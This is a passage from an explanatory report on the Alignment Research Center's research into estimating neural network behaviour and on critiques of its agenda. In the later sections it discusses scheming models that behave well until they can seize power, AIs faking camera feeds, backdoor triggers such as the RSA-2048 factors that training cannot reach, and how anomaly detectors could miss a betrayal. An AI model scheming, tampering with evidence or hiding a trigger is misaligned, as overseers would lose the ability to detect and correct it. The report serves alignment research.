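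A second layer makes this harder, because its inputs are no longer normal. Suppose two such units have independent inputs, and a third unit applies ReLU to the first output minus the second. This difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If it were normal, the third unit's average output would be about 0.329. The true value is 0.282, so this estimate is 17% too high. The error arises because the difference is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both units are off.

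Wider layers reduce this problem, because a sum of many independent quantities is close to normally distributed. If the third unit added 50 outputs and subtracted 50 others, the same method would be off by only about 0.1%.

For a whole network, an algorithm can carry a list of means μ and a table of covariances Σ from layer to layer:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another.
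2. Multiply by the layer's weights W. The new means are Wμ and the new covariances are WΣWᵀ.
3. Treat each result as normal and use the one-unit formulas to find the mean and variance after ReLU.
4. For each pair of units, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first is positive and by the probability that the second is. If both means are 0, this leaves a quarter of the covariance.
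5. Repeat for each layer and return the means at the output.

Researchers have used versions of this method since at least 1999. Means and covariances are the first- and second-order cumulants. Higher-order cumulants describe how groups of three or more values vary together. They are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a layer's values depart from one. ARC's algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K. A larger K usually makes the estimate more accurate, but the tables of cumulants grow quickly with each order. For a layer of 256 units, the second-order table has about 65,000 entries, the third-order table 17 million and the fourth-order table 4.3 billion.

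ARC proposed cumulant propagation in 2022, but it needed two changes to compete with sampling. The covariance between different units is typically only about 1/√n in a layer of width n, so step 4 can ignore its higher powers. But a unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not shrink as the layer gets wider, so the first change is to calculate that part more exactly. The second, needed only when K is odd, is to add one number that summarises the next order. Without these changes, the error stops falling as the network gets wider, and the method does worse than sampling.

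### Wide random networks

In May 2026, Wilson Wu and colleagues reported a proof that, for MLPs with a fixed number of layers, the basic algorithm matches sampling in squared error averaged over random weights. Both methods need time of order n²/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε², where n is the network's width. When the target squared error is of order 1/n² or smaller, a version that stores the larger tables in compressed form needs time of order only n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n.

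The proofs cover only networks with polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The researchers think they could extend the proofs to other functions with more work. The theorems also describe what happens as the width grows, so they do not establish how wide a particular network has to be.

The experiments do use ReLU. Wu and colleagues tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, for K from 1 to 4. They measured the true averages with about 17 billion random runs. The gains at width 256 depended heavily on depth:

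| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling, for the same computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Error higher than sampling's once K reaches 4 |

"Error" here means squared error. Sampling that spreads its test inputs more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's code often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it for the hardware.

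The algorithm does even better on rare events. In one test, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold to estimate the probability that a value exceeded 3. They used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,695. ARC's algorithm had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, or roughly two in a million. It outperformed every other method they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller.

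The algorithm's main weakness is that it can become less accurate as networks get deeper. With one hidden layer it is exact, because a weighted sum of normal inputs is normal. Each later layer departs a little from a normal distribution, and these departures build up. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, going from 4 to 8 layers could multiply the squared error by 8 when K is 3 and by 16 when K is 4. The measurements roughly fit the conjecture. The error from sampling does not grow this way.

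Since the error depends on L/n, doubling a network's width should offset doubling its depth. But nobody had a method that matched sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, or when width stays fixed and the required accuracy keeps rising. In narrow networks, a larger K can make the estimate worse. ARC announced on its blog a 2026 contest with AIcrowd based on improving these algorithms. Random recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step, are also unsolved. ARC expects them to be much harder because reused weights make interesting structure more likely.

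### Training part of a network

The Alignment Research Center compares its result for random MLPs to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator's advice each time gradient descent changes the weights.

Training can make the higher cumulants important however wide the network is. Suppose a network with one very wide hidden layer learns to calculate the product of two inputs, x₁x₂, and then applies a final ReLU. The product has mean 0 and variance 1, so treating it as normal gives an average output of 0.399. The true average is 1/π, or 0.318. Adding units would only make the network calculate the product more precisely, so it would not correct the estimate.

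In 2025 ARC worked on networks of this kind, in which the first layer's weights are random and gradient descent trains only the second. The value going into the final activation function is close to a polynomial in the inputs. ARC plans to record the polynomial's coefficients during training, in tables named after the Hebrew letter shin, and give them to the estimator as advice. If the hidden layer has more units than the number of runs allowed for sampling, all the necessary tables fit in the advice.

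The estimator then has to calculate the polynomial's cumulants, which are infinite sums of products of these tables. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center reported that brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. It had only a partial solution for layers that are large but not enormous, and was looking for faster ways to calculate the terms and to recognise those small enough to leave out. It did not yet know whether the finished algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice.

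Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a random network of width 8 to imitate another of width 16. They used gradient descent on the estimated error, without running either network on sample inputs. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

One idea for fully trained networks is to find a more structured distribution from which their weights look like a typical random draw. The advice would describe that distribution, and the estimator could then treat the weights as random again. ARC does not think this works exactly as stated. For example, a network might first scramble its own weights with a one-way function, and the structure that matters would then be in the scrambled result.

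### Very small trained networks

In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. After reading each number x, the network updates its internal values h to ReLU(Wh + wx), where the weights W and w are the same at every step.

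| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully explained |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less explained; roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly explained; no competitive estimate |

For the network with 10 parameters, ARC needed a handful of calculations to get an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of random runs. The network's output is made up of a few flat pieces, and ARC checked them one by one. The 32-parameter network has too many pieces for checking each one to count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to deal with several at a time. They learned enough to build a better network by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

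The 432-parameter network has 16 internal units, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them calculate. One holds the largest number before the latest, or zero if none of those numbers is positive. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with the maximum of the numbers so far, though two of them leave out one earlier number.

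Maximums that leave out one number are useful for this task because leaving out the largest number gives the second largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change the maximum. ARC used this to build a network by hand with 22 internal units and an accuracy of 99%, but it has not shown that the trained network works the same way. The descriptions of the trained network's first five units are only approximate, and ARC did not track how errors in them affect the output. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections.

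ARC therefore cannot turn what it knows into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. It has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network, and says it would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo models a major breakthrough. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests testing a method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling on models of this size as "surprisingly difficult".

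## Would good explanations be enough to align a model?

An explanation of a network would not by itself make the network safe. Developers would have to use it to estimate how likely the network is to do serious harm, then change the network to make harm less likely. ARC has spent much less time on parts of this work than on finding explanations, and a former member of its team has questioned almost every step.

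### From explanation to training

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View*, which Winer wrote in June 2026, sets out the plan:

1. Watch the model's training and detect new structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn this structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability that the model causes a catastrophe.
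4. Train the model until this estimate is acceptably small.

The model might cause a catastrophe directly, by staging a coup, or indirectly, by sabotaging the training of a newer model that then stages one. Developers would not need to see an example of such behavior, because the estimate comes from the model's structure.

Winer lists five things that ARC needs for this:

| What ARC needs | Progress by June 2026 |
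|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Most of ARC's results, mainly for random networks |
| Tools that find structure during training and turn it into advice | No non-trivial example fully understood |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Little work, but the technical questions are now clearer |
| A precise definition of good behaviour | Very little recent work |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | Mostly set aside |

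Winer's best guess for the advice is some form of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short program, but a million random digits do not, even though "they are random" covers everything important about them. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the description of the pattern, not the random details, so it is low for both strings.

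AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, shows how this might work. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce the network, but it would have to repeat the training. A longer program might be faster, and an even longer one faster still. Winer suggests that the advice could be a series of such programs, though he calls these ideas half-baked.

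Real-world inputs are difficult because developers have samples of them but no formula for them. Winer's simplest case is a number drawn from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. Developers can use their samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the model's average output instead of running the model on each sample.

Suppose x follows a normal distribution with a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it exceeds 3 in 0.135% of cases. With 10,000 samples, estimating that figure by counting the cases above 3 typically gives an error of about 27% of the true figure. Estimating the mean and using the formula for a normal distribution reduces the error to about 3%. The second method works only if the distribution is normal, and nobody has such a simple description of the questions people ask a chatbot.

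### Deciding what to aim for

The plan also needs a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, even if it is too slow to use in practice. No short list of rules captures what people value, so Winer favours an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. Such an AI could get a good judgement from the user by improving the world or by influencing the user, and the scoring function would have to distinguish between these. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and doesn't expect ARC to be able to test any methods for years.

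A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubted that a model's computation could reveal whether the model is aligned. Whether an employee did what a manager wanted depends on the purpose of the request, the effects on other people, and whether the manager was mistaken. Similarly, a model's weights determine what it computes but not which differences in that computation matter to people.

Under ARC's plan, people would supply the scoring function and the estimator would only predict the score, so the plan doesn't depend on finding what the model should do in its weights. But even with a complete explanation of a model, developers would still have to decide what they want from it.

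### Facts that have no explanation

*Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, May 2025) recommended three posts by David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Matolcsi gave the ambitious version of the plan roughly a 0% chance of working and reported that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He still thought the research might produce a useful technique along the way.

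Matolcsi worried most about what he called empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appeared together in its training data. The full explanation involves American history, which is not in the network, so ARC would have to accept as given that the words go together. But if developers could accept any fact as given, they might also accept that the model behaves well whenever they ask it to. They would then not know whether it was scheming, that is, behaving well only to gain power later.

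ARC planned to have an algorithm build the explanation using a fixed percentage of the computation used for training. A scoring rule would reward the algorithm for explaining whatever mattered most, without drawing a strict line between the two kinds of fact. Matolcsi could not see how to write such a rule. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. If the rule rewarded deeper explanations, the algorithm might use all its computation rediscovering gravity and never explain the model's deception. ARC could instead reward the algorithm only for explaining what the model itself understands, but Matolcsi doubted that this idea made sense.

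One reply to Matolcsi was that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent finds a good balance between memorising facts and deriving them from a general theory by reducing the loss, without instructions about which facts to memorise. With the right scoring rule, the search for explanations might strike the same balance, accepting "Obama" as a bare fact but explaining any deception that came from the model's own reasoning. However, gradient descent only has to find a model that performs well. The search for explanations would also have to uncover scheming even when it made no difference to performance.

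Hilton replied that he personally thought the best case for the research rested on an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments developed well enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He thought such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete account of a network's mechanisms would be.

Matolcsi answered that even this goal would require a way to handle empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid this problem, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The one exception he could think of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and he did not find it very compelling. Developers could use a generative model to define realistic inputs, but they would then have to explain that model, which would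 also have learned from real data.

### New answers in 2026

Back at ARC in 2026, Christiano returned to the discussion and said that ARC now had much clearer answers. In 2025, ARC had been willing to treat some facts about pure computation as regularities, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. Christiano said this had been scary because ARC might equally have treated "the model tells the truth" as a regularity.

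ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much less likely a chess program is to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen.

Christiano also thought that ARC no longer needed a rule for dividing the budget between different behaviours. A network with a trillion weights would have a single explanation π of roughly a trillion numbers, built during training to cover all the structure the network had learned. An estimator G_m(X | π) would use π to answer typical questions X about the network with a computing budget of m. π would leave out endless unstructured details, but the estimator would capture more of them as m increased. A very specific question that took n bits to state might need another n bits of advice.

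Christiano proposed learning facts about the outside world from data, accepting them as given, and deducing the model's behaviour from them. The method would give priority to simple facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should not accept it as given. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the data to learn. Christiano expected to be able to test the approach quickly once ARC could explain networks in purely computational settings.

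Another of Matolcsi's objections concerned explanations that rely on somebody's goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. An explanation of an AI that hires people or builds another AI would need similar steps. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" fits both an AI that protects the diamond and one that fakes the picture. Christiano agreed that developers would be unsure whether an AI built by another AI was aligned, and said the AI that built it would be unsure too. ARC could offer its methods to AIs doing research as well as to human researchers, but it could not promise that every later system would be aligned.

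Christiano acknowledged that these answers made the agenda look much more ambitious, but he thought they moved the difficulty to its earlier steps and made the rest of the plan look much more plausible. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer familiar enough with the work to respond. The answers are still plans. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

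Matolcsi also raised a practical problem. AI companies may build new models by training an old base model further, in which case ARC would have missed the start of training. He thought ARC might have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch.

### What counts as an unusual reason?

The Alignment Research Center originally proposed MAD as a way to notice when a camera shows a diamond in a vault for a different reason than usual. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define "a different reason" well enough. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which never happened in training, and the AI builds its own swarm to stop them. The diamond stays in the vault, but it is unclear whether it stays there for the usual reason.

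ARC's researchers agreed that a detector based only on training examples would raise some false alarms like this. Matolcsi expected them constantly, even when a robber merely used a new type of drill, while his colleagues expected them only in stranger situations. Neither side could test its view, because nobody had a working algorithm.

A scheming model creates the opposite problem. It behaves well in training to gain power later, and eventually betrays its owners to gain power now. If "the usual reason" includes seeking power, the detector will miss the betrayal. A narrower definition might catch it, but would bring back the false alarms.

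ARC tried to get around these difficulties by using the traces that half-finished tampering leaves. The idea was to delete some of the AI's actions and predict what the cameras would then show. If the AI was protecting the diamond honestly, the diamond might now be gone, but all the cameras would show the same thing. If the AI was faking the picture, one camera might show a diamond while another showed an empty pedestal.

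Matolcsi thought this was clever and might be useful in some cases, but he had several objections:

- It had no clear connection to heuristic explanations.
- Checking every subset of the actions takes exponential time. With 40 actions there are about a trillion subsets. He thought a more efficient search could probably solve this.
- The AI might hire people to tamper with all the cameras. Deleting the instruction to hire them would undo the whole plan at once and leave no inconsistency.
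- A robber might be tampering with the cameras while the AI defended them. Deleting half of the AI's actions would let the robber change half the pictures, so an honest AI would look guilty.

ARC hoped to handle the case of hired helpers by deleting parts of the explanation rather than deleting actions, but Matolcsi never understood how this would work. ARC acknowledged the problem with the robber but had no solution.

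ARC had also considered an easier version, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer. The detector has to notice when a fast, untrusted model would give a different answer, without taking longer than the fast model. Matolcsi was pessimistic about this version too. A chess network might often choose the same move as a program that searches every possible continuation, but he could not imagine matching the network's internal values to steps in that search.

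The Alignment Research Center had been optimistic about this step in 2022, but by June 2026, according to Winer, nobody had turned MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for one. He wrote, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", and he did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but they had mostly put MAD aside to study why models achieve a low loss.

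People outside ARC have also worked on MAD. *MAD Agenda*, a personal research plan, aims to propose mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. The experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* suggest that existing detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

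### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

Without MAD, the plan depends on choosing the right quantity to estimate. Christiano gave a chess example in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*. An estimator would never output a statement that a program isn't trying to win, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning should be lower in games where the program isn't trying. Similarly, developers could estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over.

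A model might take over so skilfully that an investigation would find nothing. Developers could instead ask what they would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most revealing moment. Christiano thought reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, but he called the approach "far from bulletproof". Eventually ARC would have to consider the causes of what people observe, not only the observations. MAD was supposed to do that, so it is optional only if developers can accept relying on observations alone.

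Matolcsi had also questioned what would determine whether an action was catastrophic. ARC often assumed that developers had a trusted model that could recognise any catastrophic action but was too slow to check every action. The researchers hoped to work backwards from its classifications to the relevant parts of the untrusted model, but according to Matolcsi they had no plan for doing so. He also noted the unstated assumption that a trusted model would stay trustworthy throughout a very long investigation.

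A realistic description of the inputs is equally important. Suppose an analysis shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a message is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Under the presumption of independence, one would multiply the three probabilities, but people who send unkind messages may be more likely to send untrue ones. Analyzing the weights cannot establish this correlation unless the model has learned it.

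ARC replied in 2025 that the estimator needed only as much information as the model had. A model waiting for a signal to attack would need some information about how likely the signal was, and the estimator could use the same information. Matolcsi thought this was reasonable, but it meant the method would not help much with ordinary misbehaviour, since a model may have no information about how often people will provoke it. If the aim was to extract from the model a probability it was actively considering, he thought ARC was back at the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano's newer plan of learning facts about the inputs from data could help with the correlation, but only if the data revealed it.

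An estimate can also be useful when its exact value is unreliable. Hilton has pointed out that rare failures can become much more common when the inputs change. Matolcsi thought adversarial training against such estimates was promising, and supported experiments with much simpler tools. But he thought that without knowing any input that makes a model fail, it would be very hard to describe a realistic set of inputs on which it is likely to fail.

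Some triggers would defeat the method even if the estimates were perfect. In an example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that people may one day have enough computing power to factorise. The model can confirm the factors by multiplying them. Developers who don't have the factors can include them in an input only by chance, with a probability far below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Training would have almost no effect on such a tiny risk. ARC acknowledged the problem and thought solving it would need a more sophisticated kind of estimate, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

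He also doubted that accurate estimates were possible for ordinary language models. Suppose someone gives ChatGPT ten random English words. How likely is it to write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you"? A story could reach that ending in a huge number of ways, and he saw no way to add up their probabilities. ARC's estimates for wide random networks have since become far better than sampling, but those networks have no learned structure.

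### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano reduced the agenda to two bets. The first is that good explanations always exist, which he considered very likely. The second is that finding them is not much harder than training the network, which he gave less than even odds. He had hope for the second bet because mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, and gradient descent might do the same for the patterns it discovers.

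Hadamard matrices may be a counterexample even to the safer bet. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size that is a multiple of four. Matolcsi reported in 2025 that ARC's researchers had looked for a simple reason why they would and found none. If the bet is right, either the mathematicians are wrong or there is a simple reason that nobody has found.

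Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its ambitious goals in time. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real data, and to answer questions that sampling cannot. He was convinced that winning both bets would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

Christiano described ARC as a backup plan. He thought there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from AI systems without the systems taking over. Many of these methods rely on finding training settings that make a model behave well in new situations. ARC instead wants to estimate how the model would behave in those situations and train it on the estimate. He thought this could work even if every competitive training method produced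 models that did whatever training rewarded.

He said ARC was willing to abandon any method that scaled worse than training, and that a failure might well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

In November, Paul Christiano thought there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hoped that AI systems would work out a solution as they improved. On this forecast, ARC might learn whether its approach works only months before superintelligence arrives, leaving little time to apply it.

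## What have researchers at ARC found tractable or frustrating?

ARC's researchers have made steady progress on estimating particular quantities, but much less on defining an explanation in general. Most of those who have described the work publicly are on good terms with ARC. Some were on its staff when they wrote, and their posts also advertised jobs. Even the two sharpest critics liked their colleagues, and ARC publicised one critic's posts on its blog. People who had a bad time there may not have written about it.

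### Mark Xu, 2023

Xu was one of ARC's first two researchers and was still on its permanent team of three when he spoke to Filan in July 2023. He called the first quarter of that year "a bit rough" and the second somewhat better, so overall progress was about as expected.

The successes he listed were narrow. ARC had fully formalized what a good estimator should do for one restricted class of circuits, and some but not all of its methods met this standard. It had also developed a variant of cumulant propagation, called reductant propagation, that tracked slightly different statistics and was more accurate on most of the circuits ARC tried. Researchers often wrote code to measure an estimator's accuracy or to search randomly for counterexamples.

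Xu gave ARC's whole plan a one-in-seven chance of working within about five years. He thought the hardest part would be formalizing heuristic arguments in a way that made them findable. Proofs are already formal, but nobody can find a short proof of most facts about a network. He did not expect ARC to fail at the later step of using the arguments. He now looks too optimistic about that step, because three years later nobody at ARC could say how mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), the use he mainly discussed with Filan, would work.

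In the interview, Filan also asked why ARC did not use maximum entropy, a standard rule for choosing the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the known facts. Xu said ARC had tried many versions, but the idea failed. Suppose a circuit has two input bits, A and B, and each is 1 half of the time. Adding a gate C that outputs 1 only when A and B are both 1, and whose output connects to nothing, should not change the estimates for A and B. But C is 1 only a quarter of the time, and a method that maximizes uncertainty across all the wires will raise the probabilities of A and B to bring C closer to a half. If the method treats A and B as independent and adds up the entropies of the three wires, the total is highest when A and B are each 1 about 59% of the time. Adding useless gates could therefore distort the estimates.

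Calculating the entropy of all the wires jointly would avoid this, because A and B determine C, but Xu recalled two of the three reasons against it. A joint distribution must give zero probability to impossible combinations of values, and working out which combinations are possible can be extremely hard. ARC also wanted its estimator to allow inconsistent values, such as A and B both being 1 while C is 0, so that it could ignore one mechanism and keep the others.

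Cherry-picked arguments were another difficulty. ARC considered running one search for arguments that raise an estimate and another for arguments that lower it, but this can fail if one kind is much easier to find. Xu preferred to give the estimator everything a search had examined, including what it threw away. The search then cannot bias the estimate on average, as long as it has no access to a value before examining it. He was not sure how well this would work in the end.

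### Dmitry Vaintrob, 2024–25

Vaintrob, a mathematician, spent about three months at ARC on a work trial in spring 2024. One of his aims was to understand the agenda and put it in its strongest form. In April 2025 he wrote that he had admired the people and much of their research, but had left convinced that the central idea was wrong.

Vaintrob had thought ARC was guilty of a motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which people make a bold claim, retreat to a modest one when challenged, and later return to the bold one. In his view, ARC moved between the modest claim that treating things as independent often works well in mathematics and statistics and the bold claim that one formal language could combine such estimates with logical proof. He did not see how the first claim supported the second. He compared the idea to DNA, which both chemists and information theorists study, though this does not mean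 that some larger theory unites their fields.

One of his examples shows why he kept logic and statistics apart. A quarter of whole numbers are multiples of 4 and a sixth are multiples of 6, so the presumption of independence implies that 1/24 are multiples of both. The true figure is 1/12. The estimate is too low because multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are all even. Among even numbers, half are multiples of 4 and a third are multiples of 6, and these two properties really are independent, so a sixth of even numbers, or a twelfth of all numbers, have both. But justifying the last step requires proving that the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are exactly the multiples of 12, which already gives the answer without the statistics.

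He changed his mind after a conversation with Scott Aaronson. Colleagues at ARC had told him about the no-coincidence principle, but he had not seen why it mattered to heuristic arguments. The argument that persuaded him starts with a circuit that has many input bits and five output bits, and never outputs 00000. A random function would almost certainly output 00000 for some input, so according to the principle there should be a reason in the circuit's code. There are several possibilities:

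- **A logical reason.** The circuit always sets its last output bit to 1.
- **A statistical reason.** The last output bit depends on only three of the input bits. These have eight possible combinations, so a random rule would give 1 for all of them with a probability of 1/256. That is unlikely, but not outrageous.

The reason for a circuit's behavior can also depend on a deep theorem. Vaintrob imagined a circuit that checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved, and outputs 0 as long as they hold. Explaining why this circuit always outputs 0 requires knowing that the hypothesis is true.

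Fully explaining why circuits behave in surprising ways would therefore require both proofs and statistical models. An explanation might prove what one part of a circuit does and treat another part as random. This gave Vaintrob the link he had been missing, without using prime numbers. He understood a heuristic argument roughly as a description of a narrower class of circuits. A circuit that never outputs 00000 would be very surprising among all circuits, but much less surprising among circuits whose last bit depends on three inputs.

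Vaintrob admitted that he might have been swayed partly by his respect for Aaronson, whom he did not expect to hold silly views. He also kept several of his criticisms:

- Some true statements have no proof, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour behind a secret key. Any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle will therefore almost certainly be false or impossible to prove.
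- There is no single correct presumption of independence. Whether two parts of a circuit are independent is itself a mathematical question, and someone has to answer it for each kind of circuit.
- Twin primes are a poor way to introduce the idea, especially to mathematicians, because the deep results about them do not resemble the simple combinations of logic and statistics that ARC wants.
- ARC did not yet have results exciting enough to show that the field was productive.

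He had once sketched an argument that, under some assumptions, heuristic arguments could add nothing to ordinary logic except perhaps new axioms. He no longer thought this was fatal, because equations with whole-number solutions can encode any logical statement, yet mathematicians have many useful techniques specific to solving them.

Vaintrob accepted that ARC was asking a sensible question, but he had seen little evidence that ARC could answer it. He advised ARC to spend less time on universal questions about logic and cryptography and more on particular systems with specific assumptions. He thought ARC was already moving in that direction, and its later work on random half-spaces and random MLPs fits his advice.

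### David Matolcsi, 2023–25

Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher for 15 months, until January 2025. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, a collection of his short posts, he wrote that he had been very sceptical of the agenda from the beginning. He stayed because he hoped either to be convinced or to show that it could not work, which would free his colleagues to do something else. After about six months, he and Christiano and Xu were repeating the same arguments without persuading each other. Two months later, visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research, but he stayed another seven months.

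He spent most of his time asking variations of three questions. What does it mean to estimate a probability only as well as the model can? How could an explanation still apply when an AI gets someone else to act for it? What kind of mathematical object is a heuristic argument, if it is supposed to explain everything a model does? He joked that when he left, ARC should have replaced him with a rock that had "Isn't this clearly impossible?" written on it. Christiano and Xu always gave answers that sounded convincing at the time, but he could not reproduce them afterwards.

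Someone who had discussed the details with Matolcsi replied that he might have misunderstood only the finer points, because his objections concerned steps well into the argument. Matolcsi disagreed, because friends who knew nothing about ARC usually came up with the same questions within minutes. He still could not tell whether he was bad at following sound arguments or his colleagues were deluding themselves.

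According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), Matolcsi volunteered soon after joining ARC to write public explanations of its plans. He kept putting this off because he could never describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, and he took much of the blame for how little ARC had published about them.

Part of the problem was that the plans were unfinished. Replying to the same post in 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025" about how an algorithm should divide its effort between the many things it could explain, which Matolcsi had treated as a central question. Matolcsi and Vaintrob are both trained mathematicians who spent months trying to understand the agenda, so newcomers who were confused in those years probably didn't just lack ability.

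Matolcsi blamed his long stay at ARC largely on cowardice. He was bad at coding, thought of mathematics as his main skill, and found the few other AI safety jobs for mathematicians even less promising. He later joined the European AI Office, where he enjoyed enforcing regulations more than he had enjoyed research. He did not accuse the people still at ARC of cowardice, since some thought it more likely to succeed than he did, and those working on narrower problems could reasonably leave the big questions to others. He had enjoyed working there, apart from feeling guilty that his work was useless.

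### After the benchmark

ARC's decision to compete with random sampling also changed its researchers' daily work. In *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman, who first came to ARC as an intern in 2022, credited the decision with the unusually fast progress of 2025. Researchers could test any method with an experiment or a proof, and they had better questions. They could ask how to match sampling on a two-layer network with only the second layer trained, instead of what properties an ideal estimator should have.

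The results for random MLPs that ARC published the following May support Neyman's enthusiasm for its new direction. Readers might discount his enthusiasm on its own, because he was promoting that direction in a post that invited people to apply.

The physicist who spent two weeks at ARC in December 2025 noticed the difference too. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, he recalled that eliciting latent knowledge had made sense to him as philosophy, but he could not see how to turn it into experiments on existing models. On his visit, he found the problems "astonishingly concrete". ARC seemed to him to run much like a university computer science lab, with individual projects, papers, talks and regular meetings about whatever was holding people up. He had a lot of fun and hoped to keep thinking about his problems after he left. But his colleagues had chosen those problems to suit his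 background, so he was unlikely to run into the questions Matolcsi had been unable to answer.

Winer, by then on the full-time staff, described a similar effect in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* in June 2026. Work on concrete problems clarified the overall plan, and the clearer plan led to more technical progress. He wrote that ARC was still learning something important each time it built an estimator for a new kind of network. He was much less satisfied with its attempts to describe the structure a network learns, for which it still lacked a good example.

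### Which tasks suit a theorist?

The accounts suggest that trained theorists do best when they have a precisely defined object to study and a way to tell whether an answer is good enough.

| Task | How ARC can tell if it has succeeded | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate an average for one kind of random object | Compare error and running time with sampling | Several results since 2025 |
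| Extend an estimator to a new kind of network | Compare with sampling | Easy to divide among researchers |
| Estimate an average from real data | Compare error for the same number of samples | Precise questions, but little work yet |
| Turn learned structure into advice | Compare with sampling on trained networks | Half-baked; needs better toy examples |
| Formalize heuristic arguments for all of mathematics | Check a list of partly informal requirements | On the back burner by January 2025 |
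| Detect when a model acts for an unusual reason | No agreed test | Mostly set aside |
| Decide what a model should aim for | No agreed test | Winer's choice as the most neglected |

Winer thought outsiders still needed too much background to work on the questions about real data. Deciding what a model should aim for requires a strong grasp of how ARC's methods would work and decent knowledge of alignment in general. Winer knew of few people with both, and hoped to learn enough to start on the problem himself.

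ARC found its matrix completion problems and its 432-parameter network very hard, even though the questions were precise. The benchmark makes failures easy to see. Matolcsi and his colleagues could argue for more than a year without settling anything, but researchers can tell when an estimator does worse than sampling, even if they don't know why.

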